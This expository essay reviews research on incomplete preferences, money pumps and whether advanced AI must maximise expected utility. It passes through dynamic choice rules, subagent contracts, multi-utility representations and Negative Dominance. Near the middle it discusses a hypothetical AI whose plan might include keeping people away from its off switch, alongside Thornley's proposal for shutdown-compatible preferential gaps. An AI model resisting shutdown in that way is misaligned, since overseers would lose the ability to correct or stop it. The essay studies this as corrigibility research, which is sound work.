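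Petersen proves that when there are no chance events, an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences is unexploitable, even if it applies Strong Maximality at each node without planning ahead. A forcing pump would have to lead the agent through a preference cycle that includes a strict preference, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles.

Opportunism requires planning. A naive agent picks the best plan available at each node, starts it, and reconsiders at the next node, without predicting whether it will change its mind. Naive planners can abandon a plan halfway, but Petersen proves that they don't if they follow Dynamic Strong Maximality and the tree has no chance events. Any plan that is acceptable now stays acceptable as the agent carries it out, and any continuation that the agent later finds acceptable belongs to a plan that was acceptable at the start. The agent can therefore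 reach every result that Strong Maximality permits in the tree as a whole, and no others.

The proof extends to trees with chance events, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A coin toss meets this condition, but the condition fails if a dealer sells the album only to customers he expects never to resell it, because an agent's chance of getting the album then depends on its plans for it. Naive agents with complete preferences need the same condition, so it isn't specific to incomplete preferences.

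A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices, which is hard when its preferences leave those choices open. Petersen uses a method devised by Rabinowicz, in which the agent works through the tree once for each choice it might make at a node where its preferences don't settle the matter, and then compares the solutions. With Strong Maximality alone, this doesn't guarantee opportunism, because the agent compares options branch by branch, and an option that is acceptable within its own branch may be worse than something on another branch. Dynamic Strong Maximality does guarantee opportunism, and for sophisticated agents it does so even when probabilities depend on later plans. Resolute agents are opportunistic by definition, since they never carry out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

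These guarantees require the agent to have memory, because the third step compares its remaining plans with plans that are no longer available. The rule therefore violates separability, as the critics' policy does.

With chance events, the guarantees also depend on how the agent ranks gambles, which its attitudes to the prizes don't determine. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone puts a dollar in the left box. One principle permits the agent to take either box because, however the coin landed, it has no preference between their contents. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues against that principle and for one that requires the left box. The left box gives an even chance of the egg plus a dollar or the album plus a dollar, and the right box gives the same chances of the same prizes without the dollar. Petersen's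 agent would also take the left box, because it prefers one gamble to another when every utility function in a set gives the first a higher expected utility, as they all do for the left box.

Petersen continues this work in *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which Petersen's website lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the paper characterises the most permissive rule of its kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. Petersen also warns in the abstract that rejecting Completeness can conflict with consistent choice over time, even in mundane decisions where preferences never change.

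### Contracts that fill the gaps

Wentworth's colleague Nate Soares later persuaded him that subagents who can sign contracts with each other would agree to give up some of their vetoes, and that the committee would end up with complete preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the argument with a pizza that the two of them have to share. Their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
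| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza. Three times, someone offers to exchange their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, they could sometimes get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

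John therefore promises not to block anchovy when they have mushroom, and David promises not to block pepperoni when they have anchovy. The pair now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. This bargain would be unfair to David if offers of pepperoni came much more often than offers of anchovy, because he would often give up a utility point and seldom get anything back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making a promise binding only with some probability, chosen to keep the overall chance of ending up with anchovy the same.

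To put numbers on this, suppose that the pair starts with cheese and that each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The chances of ending up with each pizza are then:

| | Vetoes | Both promises certain | David's promise binds with probability 7/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
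| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| David's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.056 | 3.072 |
| John's expected utility | 3.024 | 3.104 | 3.072 |

With these offers both men gain from the certain promises, but John gains more. The randomised contract differs from the vetoes only in replacing a 4.8% chance of mushroom with a 4.8% chance of pepperoni. David and John both prefer this, whatever they think of anchovy.

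Wentworth and Lorell's general argument concerns what they call strong incompleteness, where a system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The agent with the egg and the album is an example, since it prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg but ranks neither against the album. They argue that such a system can always add a preference for C over A with one probability and for B over C with another, and choose the probabilities so that C remains as likely as before while B becomes more likely and A less likely.

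If a system's preferences aren't strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them. Suppose the system has no preference between A and C, and prefers B to A. It must then have a preference between B and C, and by transitivity it must prefer B. The system can therefore group options it has no preference between, and rank the groups. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable, because a system with other preferences has an incentive to change them. They present this argument as a sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous.

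The conclusion is only about ranking pizzas. To maximise expected utility, a system must also rank gambles between pizzas in a way that satisfies Independence, and the contracts don't establish that it would.

Among the other problems Wentworth and Lorell list is that the subagents plan ahead when they sign a contract but not when they trade. If local vegetarians wanted to trade sausage for mushroom, a pair of subagents that thought ahead would want mushroom for its resale value, and the contract would have to allow for that. The subagents also need to agree on how likely each offer is. In the comments on the essay, one reader points out that making contracts takes resources and that rational parties can't always agree on an efficient trade, as a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows. Another imagines two castaways and a rescue boat with room for one, and says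 neither castaway would sign a contract that left him behind.

### Thornley's counterexamples

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proposed never settling for anything worse than what one turned down, replied that the argument works only against short-sighted vetoes. An agent can also refuse to settle for anything worse than what it will be able to get later. If David and John can see that anchovy leads to pepperoni, they will accept it without a contract. If they can't, they won't notice that they have missed anything, so missing it gives them no incentive to change their preferences.

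Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or training could complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't plan ahead. Thornley calls this an interesting result but denies that it supports the original argument, in which advanced agents themselves recognise that they must maximise utility to avoid dominated strategies. He also denies that completing the agent's preferences always helps.

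Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between the egg and the album, and the developer doesn't know what will follow. There is a 50% chance that taking the album will lead to an offer of the egg plus a dollar, and a 50% chance that taking the egg will lead to an offer of the album plus a dollar. The agent takes the egg with probability p. It follows a dominated strategy if it takes the egg when the album leads to the sweetened egg, or the album when the egg leads to the sweetened album. The probability of this is

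0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Making the agent always prefer one of the two changes nothing.

If the chances are 60% and 40%, the probability becomes 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. The developer can reduce it to 0.4 by making the agent always take the album. But then the agent can never end up with the album plus a dollar, so the change doesn't simply replace worse results with better ones. To get below 0.4, the developer would have to make the agent look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead can avoid dominated strategies without filling the gaps in its preferences.

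Thornley adds that short-sighted agents with complete preferences can benefit from commitments too. A pizza owner who ranks every topping might do better by committing to accept mushroom if mushroom usually leads to sausage. The commitment helps because it makes up for the owner's lack of foresight, so the benefit doesn't depend on filling a gap in the owner's preferences.

Wentworth answered that foresight isn't enough, because an agent can plan for the future without knowing which offers it will get. For example, when someone offers David and John anchovy, they don't know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Wentworth suspects that small decision trees misrepresent realistic environments by giving most trades no chance of happening. He also observed that the agents in Thornley's examples are indifferent between completing their preferences and leaving them incomplete.

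Thornley replied that an agent with a model of future offers can treat each choice as a gamble. Suppose taking the album has a 50% chance of leading to an offer of the egg plus a dollar, which the agent would accept with probability p. Taking the album then gives a 0.5p chance of ending up with the egg plus a dollar, and the album otherwise. If the agent prefers this gamble to the egg, it takes the album. If it has no preference between them, keeping the egg isn't a dominated strategy. He conceded that an agent's indifference to completing its preferences remains a problem for anyone who wants those preferences to stay incomplete.

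Suppose that in the pizza example David and John know the chances of each offer but not which offers will come, and that they apply Petersen's rule to whole plans, which settle the offers they will accept at each stage. Voting on each offer gives each of them 3.024, while the certain promises give them 3.056 and 3.104. So before the first offer arrives, the rule eliminates the plan of using vetoes.

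However, a single utility maximiser could have followed either contract. Adding David's and John's utilities gives mushroom 3, anchovy 4 and pepperoni 5, the same ranking that the certain promises produce. Counting David's utilities twice gives mushroom 4 and both anchovy and pepperoni 7. An agent with those utilities always accepts anchovy in exchange for mushroom and is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so it could follow the randomised contract. With foresight, David and John don't need a contract, but they may still behave exactly as if they had signed one.

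### Whether following the rule completes the preferences

An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality might gradually lose its freedom to choose either way, until it behaves like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen when an agent knows its decision tree, including the chances of any random events. They rely on Bradley's distinction between what preferences permit and what an agent does. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but its preferences permitted both plans when it set out and still don't rank hay above water. If someone later gives the mule another choice, that choice belongs to the same tree, and the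 mule's original plan already covers it.

In the comments on Petersen's essay, Wentworth objected that this moves the trammelling to the first step instead of preventing it. On his reading, the agent somehow picks one of the permitted plans at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This is so even if we don't know in advance which preferences those will be.

An agent that faces two choices shows what he has in mind. On Monday it can take an egg, or an album plus a dollar. On Tuesday it can take an album, or an egg plus a dollar. It keeps everything it takes and cares only about the final collection. If it ignored the other day, its preferences would permit either option on each day. But if it takes the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday, it ends up with one of each, when it could have had one of each and two dollars. The rule eliminates that plan,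 and if the agent has gaps between the other three collections, it may follow any of the plans that remain:

| Monday | Tuesday | Value of an egg compared with an album that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | Egg plus $1 | More than $1 higher |
| Album plus $1 | Egg plus $1 | Within $1 either way |
| Album plus $1 | Album | More than $1 lower |

An agent with a fixed exchange rate between eggs and albums might follow any of the surviving plans, depending on the rate, but would never follow the eliminated plan. If an agent following the rule takes the egg on Monday, it must take another egg on Tuesday. The more choices of this kind it foresees, the more its behaviour over the whole series resembles that of an agent with a fixed exchange rate.

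Wentworth cared about this because Thornley wants to use gaps to build AI systems that let people switch them off. An agent that couldn't rank being switched off against staying on might have no reason to interfere with the switch. But Wentworth feared that if the agent chose a plan at the start and then carried it out, the plan might include keeping people away from the switch. The single-sweetening tree gives this fear some support, because the agent there has to cross a gap from the egg to the album even if it is heading for the egg plus a dollar. Petersen agreed that his rule isn't enough to make a system accept being switched off, and noted that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements.

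On completeness, Petersen replied that one series of choices doesn't reveal what an agent would do in another. An observer who fits a utility function to the first series may predict the next one wrongly, because preferential gaps differ from indifference. An agent who is indifferent between two options will prefer one of them if a dollar is added to it, but an agent with a preferential gap between them may still prefer neither.

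This matters most to someone who wants to predict the behaviour of many copies of an AI system. Copies that start with the same gaps in their preferences and receive the same offers can follow different plans, so we could not predict one copy's behaviour from the exchange rate that fits another's. Petersen's answer is less helpful to someone worried about a single system with a long plan, because that system can act with a fixed exchange rate throughout.

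### Options that nobody foresaw

All of this assumes that the agent knows its decision tree, or at least assigns a probability to everything that might happen. Real agents meet options they never considered. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) studies trees that grow in ways the decision-maker can't model accurately in advance, and traces the idea to earlier economists' work on entrepreneurship and surprise.

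Surprises can either preserve an agent's freedom or reduce it. If the agent with the egg from Monday had not expected Tuesday's choice, it could take the album without breaking any rule, because it never knew that it could have had the extra two dollars. But suppose an agent picks the album over the egg, expecting no further offers, and is then offered the egg less a dollar in exchange. Petersen extends his rule to such cases by forbidding the agent to take anything worse than what it knew it could have had. The agent must now keep the album, although it doesn't prefer it to the egg less a dollar and didn't choose its plan with this offer in mind.

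Petersen proves that this kind of trammelling has limits. If a surprise adds new steps but no new results, the agent remains as free to choose between results as before. If it adds new results, the limit depends on what Petersen calls comparability classes. The agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two options in different classes. For example, an agent might rank eggs with various amounts of cash against each other, and do the same for albums with cash, but never rank an egg against an album. However many surprises it meets, it stays free to choose between the best egg-and-cash option anywhere in the tree and the best album-and-cash option. In general, the agent stays free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

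The proof assumes that the agent's options divide into such classes, which most gaps prevent. The owner of the wedding album would presumably give it up for the egg plus a million dollars. The egg plus a million is then comparable with both the egg and the album, though those two aren't comparable with each other, so no division into classes is possible. The pizza example has the same problem, because David and John both rank sausage above everything else. Petersen has another result that doesn't need the classes, but it protects the agent's freedom only among options that no other option beats. In the pizza example, only sausage meets that condition.

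The limit on trammelling therefore protects an agent's gaps only if no amount of money can close them. Thornley's proposal calls for such gaps between being switched off and staying on. The limit doesn't protect ordinary gaps, like the one between the egg and the album. Petersen also leaves out trees that combine surprises with chance events, though he expects similar conclusions there.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether an agent's preferences have stayed incomplete. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, study how to test this when the observer can't control which options the agent gets. They find that without Completeness, it is computationally hard to check whether a set of choices fits any preference at all. An observer who controlled the options could test the agent more directly by offering it the sweetened egg and the sweetened album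 on separate occasions.

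## Replacing one utility function with a set of them

Petersen's agent prefers one gamble to another when every utility function in a set ranks the first higher. A defender of the exploitation argument who can't save Completeness could adopt the weaker conclusion that advanced AI would act as if it had such a set, and would avoid any plan that every function in the set ranks below an available alternative.

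Doubts about Completeness are as old as the theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether the axiom is an appropriate idealisation (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). In 1962 Aumann, who described the cocoa drinker, gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without Completeness. He found the axiom hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

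### Preference by unanimity

A multi-utility representation of an agent's preferences is a set U of utility functions such that, for any two lotteries X and Y,

X ≽ Y if and only if EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ(X) is the expected utility of X according to u. The agent strictly prefers X if, in addition, at least one function ranks X higher. If the functions disagree, the agent has a preferential gap. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets such preferences as the unanimous verdict of a family of complete ones, and notes that some decision-makers really do consist of several agents. The committee of subagents with vetoes is a case of this kind.

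Suppose an agent has two utility functions. One assigns 10 to a Fabergé egg, 2 to a wedding album and 0 to nothing. The other assigns 2 to the egg, 10 to the album and 0 to nothing. Three lotteries then have these expected utilities:

| Lottery | Egg-lover's function | Album-lover's function |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of the egg, otherwise nothing | 8 | 1.6 |
| Coin flip between the egg and the album | 6 | 6 |
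| 50% chance of the album, otherwise nothing | 1 | 5 |

The agent prefers the second lottery to the third because the second has higher expected utility on both functions. The agent has a preferential gap between the first lottery and each of the others.

The multi-utility theorem gives conditions under which such a set exists. With finitely many outcomes, preferences have a multi-utility representation if and only if they satisfy Transitivity, Independence (for ties as well as strict preferences) and a version of Continuity. McCarthy and colleagues trace the finite case to work by Shapley and Baucells in 1998. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved an influential version in 2004 that also covers some infinite sets of outcomes.

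The proof is geometrical. Independence implies that an agent's preference between two lotteries depends only on how their probabilities differ. For example, the second lottery in the table replaces a 50% chance of nothing in the third with a 50% chance of the egg, and the agent must welcome that replacement wherever it occurs. If the agent welcomes two changes, it also welcomes their combination. The welcome changes therefore form a cone, and Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. We can carve out any such cone with flat cuts through the space of possible changes, and each cut corresponds to a utility function. If the agent's preferences are complete, one cut is enough.

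The theorem needs a different version of Continuity from the one in the list of four axioms. Suppose Z scores (0, 0) on an agent's two utility functions, Y scores (1, 0) and X scores (1, 1). The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise scores (p, p), which is below Y on the first function whenever p is less than 1. No such gamble is better than Y, so the agent violates the original axiom. The replacement says that, for any options X, Y and Z, if the agent likes Z less than every gamble between X and Y that has some chance of giving X, then it likes Y at least as much as Z. For agents that satisfy the other three axioms, the two versions are equivalent.

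Someone may also have a gap between two options simply because they lack information, as Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) observe in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*. We can then pair each utility function in the set with its own probabilities. Suppose an agent cares only about expected money and thinks the chance of drawing a red ball is between 40% and 60%. It prefers a bet that pays £100 on red to £30 for certain, but has a gap between the bet and £50.

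### Dropping Continuity as well

Without any version of Continuity, a set of ordinary utility functions may not be enough. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that if preferences are transitive, Independence alone is equivalent to a more general kind of expected utility, in which utilities can be tables of numbers. The agent compares two tables row by row, giving priority to the first number in each row and using later numbers only to break ties, as in lexicographic utility. One table ranks above another only if each of its rows ranks above the corresponding row in the other.

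Suppose the delivery robot puts safety first, but now also cares about how many homes it spares from noise, and has no exchange rate between homes and parcels:

| Route | Risk of a fatal crash | Expected parcels | Expected homes spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 0.0010 | 12 | 3 |
| Park | 0.0010 | 10 | 8 |
| Motorway | 0.0011 | 1,000 | 100 |

One row of the robot's utility lists safety and then parcels, and the other lists safety and then homes. The canal and the park both beat the motorway in each row because they are safer. The canal is better for parcels and the park is better for homes, so the robot has a gap between them.

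Zaffalon and Miranda work directly with the cone of welcome changes. This approach doesn't require Continuity and can represent distinctions that sets of probabilities can't. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* drops Transitivity as well as Continuity and still obtains a representation.

All these models keep Independence, which is a problem for the exploitation argument. Gustafsson has no money pump for an agent that violates Independence only because it can't rank two gambles, and he rules this case out by assuming Completeness. So we can't give up Completeness and still rely on money pumps to justify all of Independence. Someone who wants to use the multi-utility model needs another reason to expect that an AI system's incomplete preferences will satisfy Independence.

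### When a set of functions acts like one

If we grant Independence, much of the original conclusion returns. Suppose a town planner has one plot of land and two utility functions, one for reading and one for exercise:

| Building | Reading | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 | 0 |
| Swimming pool | 0 | 10 |
| Small hall | 4 | 4 |

No building is at least as good as another on both counts, so she may choose any of the three. We can't describe her as maximising a weighted average of the two functions, because no weights put the hall first. If reading has weight w and exercise has weight 1 − w, the library scores 10w, the pool 10(1 − w) and the hall 4, and the higher of the first two scores is always at least 5.

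The planner prefers a coin flip between the library and the pool to the hall, because the flip's expected score of (5, 5) beats the hall's (4, 4) on both counts. Choosing the hall is therefore a dominated strategy if she can toss a coin. An observer could invent another utility function that puts the hall first, but it would contradict her preference for the coin flip.

This generalises. We can plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are its expected scores on the two functions. An agent that can randomise can reach every point on the line between two plans, so the points available to it form a convex region. If no other plan dominates a given plan, the points that beat it on both functions lie above and to the right of it, outside the region. A straight line through the plan's point therefore separates them from the region, and this line can't slope upwards. Its slope fixes a pair of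 weights, neither of them negative, for which the plan has the highest weighted average. With more than two utility functions, a plane replaces the line.

If the hall scored (6, 6), for example, no coin flip would dominate it, and it would have the highest average for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

Repetition can have the same effect as randomising. If the planner has ten plots and the scores are added across plots, five libraries and five pools score (50, 50), while ten of the original halls score (40, 40). She then has a reason to reject ten halls even if she never tosses a coin.

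Wald's complete class theorem uses the same geometry. It concerns a statistician who must choose a rule for acting on data without knowing the true state of the world. Each rule has an expected loss in each state. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. When there are finitely many states and the statistician can randomise, every admissible rule minimises the average loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The table's columns correspond to the states, and the planner's weights correspond to the probabilities. The statistician might find evidence about which state is true, but the planner couldn't learn from any observation how much exercise is worth a point of reading.

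None of this makes the planner's preferences complete, so no single utility function can represent them, as *There are no coherence theorems* points out. The weighted average fits only her choice of plan in one decision problem, and she may use different weights in the next.

Suppose two towns each offer the planner a library, a pool or the better hall, which scores (6, 6). She builds a library in the first town, which is optimal if the weight on reading is at least 0.6, and a pool in the second, which is optimal if that weight is at most 0.4. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but together they score (10, 10), while two halls would have scored (12, 12). If she knew about both towns from the start, her plan was dominated, and she should have used the same pair of weights for both. She had no reason to do so if the second town came as a surprise.

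A commentator on the exploitation argument has suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it rolls a die before each game to pick a utility function, then uses that function for the whole game. This is nearly right, but the die must have faces for the weighted averages as well as for the original functions. Otherwise the agent would never build the better hall, since one original function ranks the library first and the other ranks the pool first. The agent must keep the same function until the game ends because, in the single-souring pump, an agent that rolled the album-lover's function at the first offer and the egg-lover's at the second would swap the egg for the album and then pay a dollar to get the egg back.

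The weaker conclusion therefore lets us predict more about an AI system that plans its whole future as one problem than about one that treats each task separately. In both cases, an observer who doesn't know the weights can still predict any choice that every weighting favours. For example, if both of the planner's functions value a larger budget, she will accept one when she doesn't have to give up anything else they value.

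### Opaque sweetening

The argument for weighted averages assumes that an agent should compare gambles by their expected scores. Philosophers who accept preferential gaps disagree about this, and the disagreement begins with the two boxes from the last section, a kind of case that Caspar Hare described in 2010:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Egg | Album |
| Left box | Album + $1 | Egg + $1 |

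Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, but the left box offers the same chances of the same prizes as the right box, plus a dollar.

Statewise Maximality and Stochastic Dominance conflict here. Statewise Maximality permits an agent not to prefer one gamble to another if, in every state, it may lack a preference for what the first yields over what the second yields. Stochastic Dominance requires it to prefer one gamble to another if, for every prize, the first gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some prize a higher chance. The multi-utility model follows Stochastic Dominance, so Petersen's agent takes the left box. On each of the two functions above, the right box has an expected utility of 6, and the left box has 6 plus the value of a dollar.

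In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Tomi Francis and Gustafsson reply to two arguments for Statewise Maximality. One is that you may now adopt the attitude you know you would have after seeing the coin. But suppose that both boxes hold an egg, and the coin toss determines which also gets a dollar. You would certainly prefer one box after the toss, but you should be indifferent before it. So you can't always adopt the attitude of your better-informed self.

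The other argument says that gambles matter only because of the outcomes they lead to, and the left box can't lead to an outcome you prefer. To apply this idea generally, we might count each state in which one gamble's prize is preferred as a point in its favour and treat states with a gap as neutral. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle. Let A+ be a sweetened version of A, with a gap between B and each of them, and let three states be equally likely:

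| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 beats G2 in state 1 and the other states are neutral, so the agent prefers G1. Similarly, it prefers G2 to G3 because of state 2, and G3 to G1 because of state 3. A trader could then use the upfront pump on an agent that ignores the past. This counts against a rule that turns neutral states into strict preferences. Statewise Maximality itself allows the agent to have no preference among the three gambles, so the trader has no cycle to exploit.

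Their positive argument starts with prizes that the agent can compare. A broken cup is worse than the egg in every respect the agent cares about. If a fair coin decides between the egg and the cup, it shouldn't matter which of them goes with heads. The same is true of the album and the cup. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
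| First | Egg | Album | Cup |
| Second | Cup | Album | Egg |
| Third | Album | Cup | Egg |
| Fourth | Album | Egg | Cup |

Each gamble differs from the one before only in swapping the cup with another prize between two states. The sure-thing principle lets the agent ignore the third state, where nothing changes, so it is indifferent between each gamble and the next. By Transitivity, it is indifferent between the first and the fourth, which differ only in having the egg and the album swapped. So the agent shouldn't mind which of those two goes with heads, although it can't rank them. It should be indifferent between the right box and a box that holds the album on heads and the egg on tails. The left box is a dollar better than that box whichever way the coin lands, so the agent should prefer the left box to the right.

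As Francis and Gustafsson stress, this argument doesn't require Completeness, so the agent needn't rank the egg against the album. Nor does the agent suffer a sure loss, since taking the right box never leaves it with something it likes less than what the left box held. Across a hundred such choices, though, it would forgo a hundred dollars in return for a mix of eggs and albums that is as likely to favour eggs as albums. A developer who noticed this would have a practical reason to train the system to respect Stochastic Dominance, and could do so without closing any gap in its preferences.

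### Negative Dominance against Independence

The planner's coin flip raises a harder problem, because she prefers it to the hall although she prefers neither the library nor the pool to the hall. This violates what the philosopher Harvey Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. The principle is hard to deny for complete preferences, where it rules out only preferring a gamble whose best prize is no better than the other gamble's worst.

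Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who collects both items. She values each additional marble as much as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk. She has a gap between what she owns and giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between what she owns and giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. Would she prefer letting a coin choose between these trades to keeping what she has? On average the coin flip brings her one matchstick and one marble, which she would gladly accept for free. But she would end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has.

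Lederman at first found it obvious that Mira need not prefer the coin flip, because the average conceals the fact that she can gain one item only by losing the other. A proof from Independence convinced him that the puzzle was real. Write (x, y) for a change of x matchsticks and y marbles:

1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0), since only matchsticks are at stake and she values them linearly. She is likewise indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
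2. By Independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and a roll of a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
3. Improve the second prize to (−4, 4) and the fourth to (4, −4). She must prefer the improved game to (0, 0).
4. The prizes (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in marbles, so an even chance of each is as good to her as (4, −2). The prizes (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of each is as good as (−2, 4).
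5. By Independence, the improved game is as good as a coin flip between (4, −2) and (−2, 4), the two trades. She must therefore prefer the coin flip to (0, 0), which Negative Dominance forbids.

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman explains that the conflict arises when an agent can't rank either of two options against a third but can rank their average against it. Mira's two trades average (1, 1), which she prefers to (0, 0). An agent could avoid the conflict if it couldn't rank some trades of marbles for matchsticks but could rank every trade of matchsticks for marbles. Lederman finds such preferences implausible, since whatever makes one kind of trade hard to judge should make the other hard too.

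Mira has three options: complete her preferences, give up Negative Dominance or give up Independence. Lederman develops a theory without Independence and proves that it is consistent and compatible with Stochastic Dominance. Under such a theory, the planner might have no preference between the coin flip and the hall. She could then choose the hall without acting against any preference, even though its score fits no weighted average.

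Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. Suppose an employer offers you a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a coin flip that gives you either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. On average, the coin flip gives you $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both than the first offer. You might reasonably prefer the first offer even if you couldn't rank it against either of the other two packages. They argue that Negative Dominance requires you to care about how you rank whole packages, when you actually care about money and holidays. This seems persuasive if you value both linearly, though Lederman could reply that they are again treating the average as if you were going to receive it.

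For an AI system, it matters whether giving up either principle leads to losses. A system that gives up Negative Dominance takes the coin flip and ends up with something it likes no less than what it had, so it loses nothing. Gustafsson has no money pump against a system that gives up Independence by leaving Mira's coin flip unranked. Such a system might still miss gains if it refused every flip. If it accepted a hundred flips, it would gain both marbles and matchsticks as long as heads came up between 34 and 66 times, which has a probability of over 99.9%. But Negative Dominance permits the system to prefer the whole series to not flipping, because many possible results of the series are better than not flipping. If it plans ahead, it can therefore accept all hundred flips without preferring any single flip to refusing it.

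### An argument against gaps in value

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue against incompleteness itself. Their subject is value, both how good a life is for the person who lives it and how good an outcome is from an impartial point of view. Suppose neither an artist's life nor a banker's life is better than the other, and that a small improvement to the artist's life makes no difference to this. A coin will decide the lives of two people:

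| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | One artist, one banker | The same, with the roles exchanged |
| Lottery 2 | Two artists with slightly improved lives | Two bankers |

Apart from the small improvement, the outcomes of the two lotteries differ only in whether someone is an artist or a banker, so no outcome of Lottery 2 seems better than any outcome of Lottery 1. By Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is therefore not better. But both lotteries give each person an even chance of either life, and the artist's life is better in Lottery 2. Tarsney and colleagues use a principle they call Personal Good, which is roughly that a lottery is better overall if it gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones, while everyone's chance of existing stays the same. This implies that Lottery 2 is better, contrary to the verdict from Negative Dominance. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that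 we should doubt the assumption that the two lives can't be ranked.

The multi-utility model lets us keep that assumption. Suppose one function assigns 10 to the artist's life, 11 to the improved version and 2 to the banker's, and the other assigns them 2, 3 and 10. If we add the two people's values, Lottery 1 always scores (12, 12). Lottery 2 scores (22, 6) on heads and (4, 20) on tails, for an average of (13, 13). Lottery 2 therefore has the higher average on both functions, although neither of its outcomes scores higher than Lottery 1's on both.

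Tarsney and colleagues accept that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural reply for people committed to incomparability, especially if they think of it as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. People who reject Negative Dominance can no longer say that it is always permissible to adopt the attitude of one's better-informed self. Giving up that claim matters little if Francis and Gustafsson's example of the two boxes with eggs is sound.

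These arguments would restore Completeness without a money pump only if Negative Dominance held along with Independence or Personal Good, and the multi-utility model keeps gaps by rejecting Negative Dominance. Even if both principles were true, they would describe how a rational or morally informed evaluator ranks gambles, and a system with gaps could violate either one without paying for what it already had. A careers service run by such a system might choose Lottery 1 and give two people slightly worse prospects than they could have had. They would have reason to complain, and the developers would have reason to change the system. The developers could make it compare lotteries under every function in its set, and it would still not rank artists against bankers.

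## Counting only the trades an AI system is likely to meet

Most of the trades in money-pump arguments will never be offered to a real machine. A defender of the exploitation argument can therefore weaken the second premise, Avoidance, so that advanced AI has to avoid exploitation only in trades that actually occur. The weaker premise is easier to believe, but we can infer less from it about an AI system's preferences, and how much less depends on which trades we count.

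### Where the pressure comes from

Yudkowsky limited his claim from the start. On Arbital, he expects optimisation to remove a wasteful behaviour only when finding a better alternative takes little computation, because no machine with finite computing power can be perfectly consistent. For example, a system might assign a 40% probability to a theorem when asked about it alone, but 60% when asked whether the theorem and a certain lemma are both true, because the lemma suggests a proof. Two claims can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, but the system never assigned both probabilities at the same time.

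Yudkowsky expects that people won't be able to predict any large inconsistency in an advanced system. If people can predict a mistake, the system can too, and a mistake serious enough for people to care about is worth fixing. He allows for exceptions. An inconsistency might do no damage, a training process might overlook one particular kind, or developers might build a powerful system by running known algorithms on a lot of computing power and then prevent it from modifying itself. He advises against any safety plan that fails if advanced AI turns out to be inconsistent.

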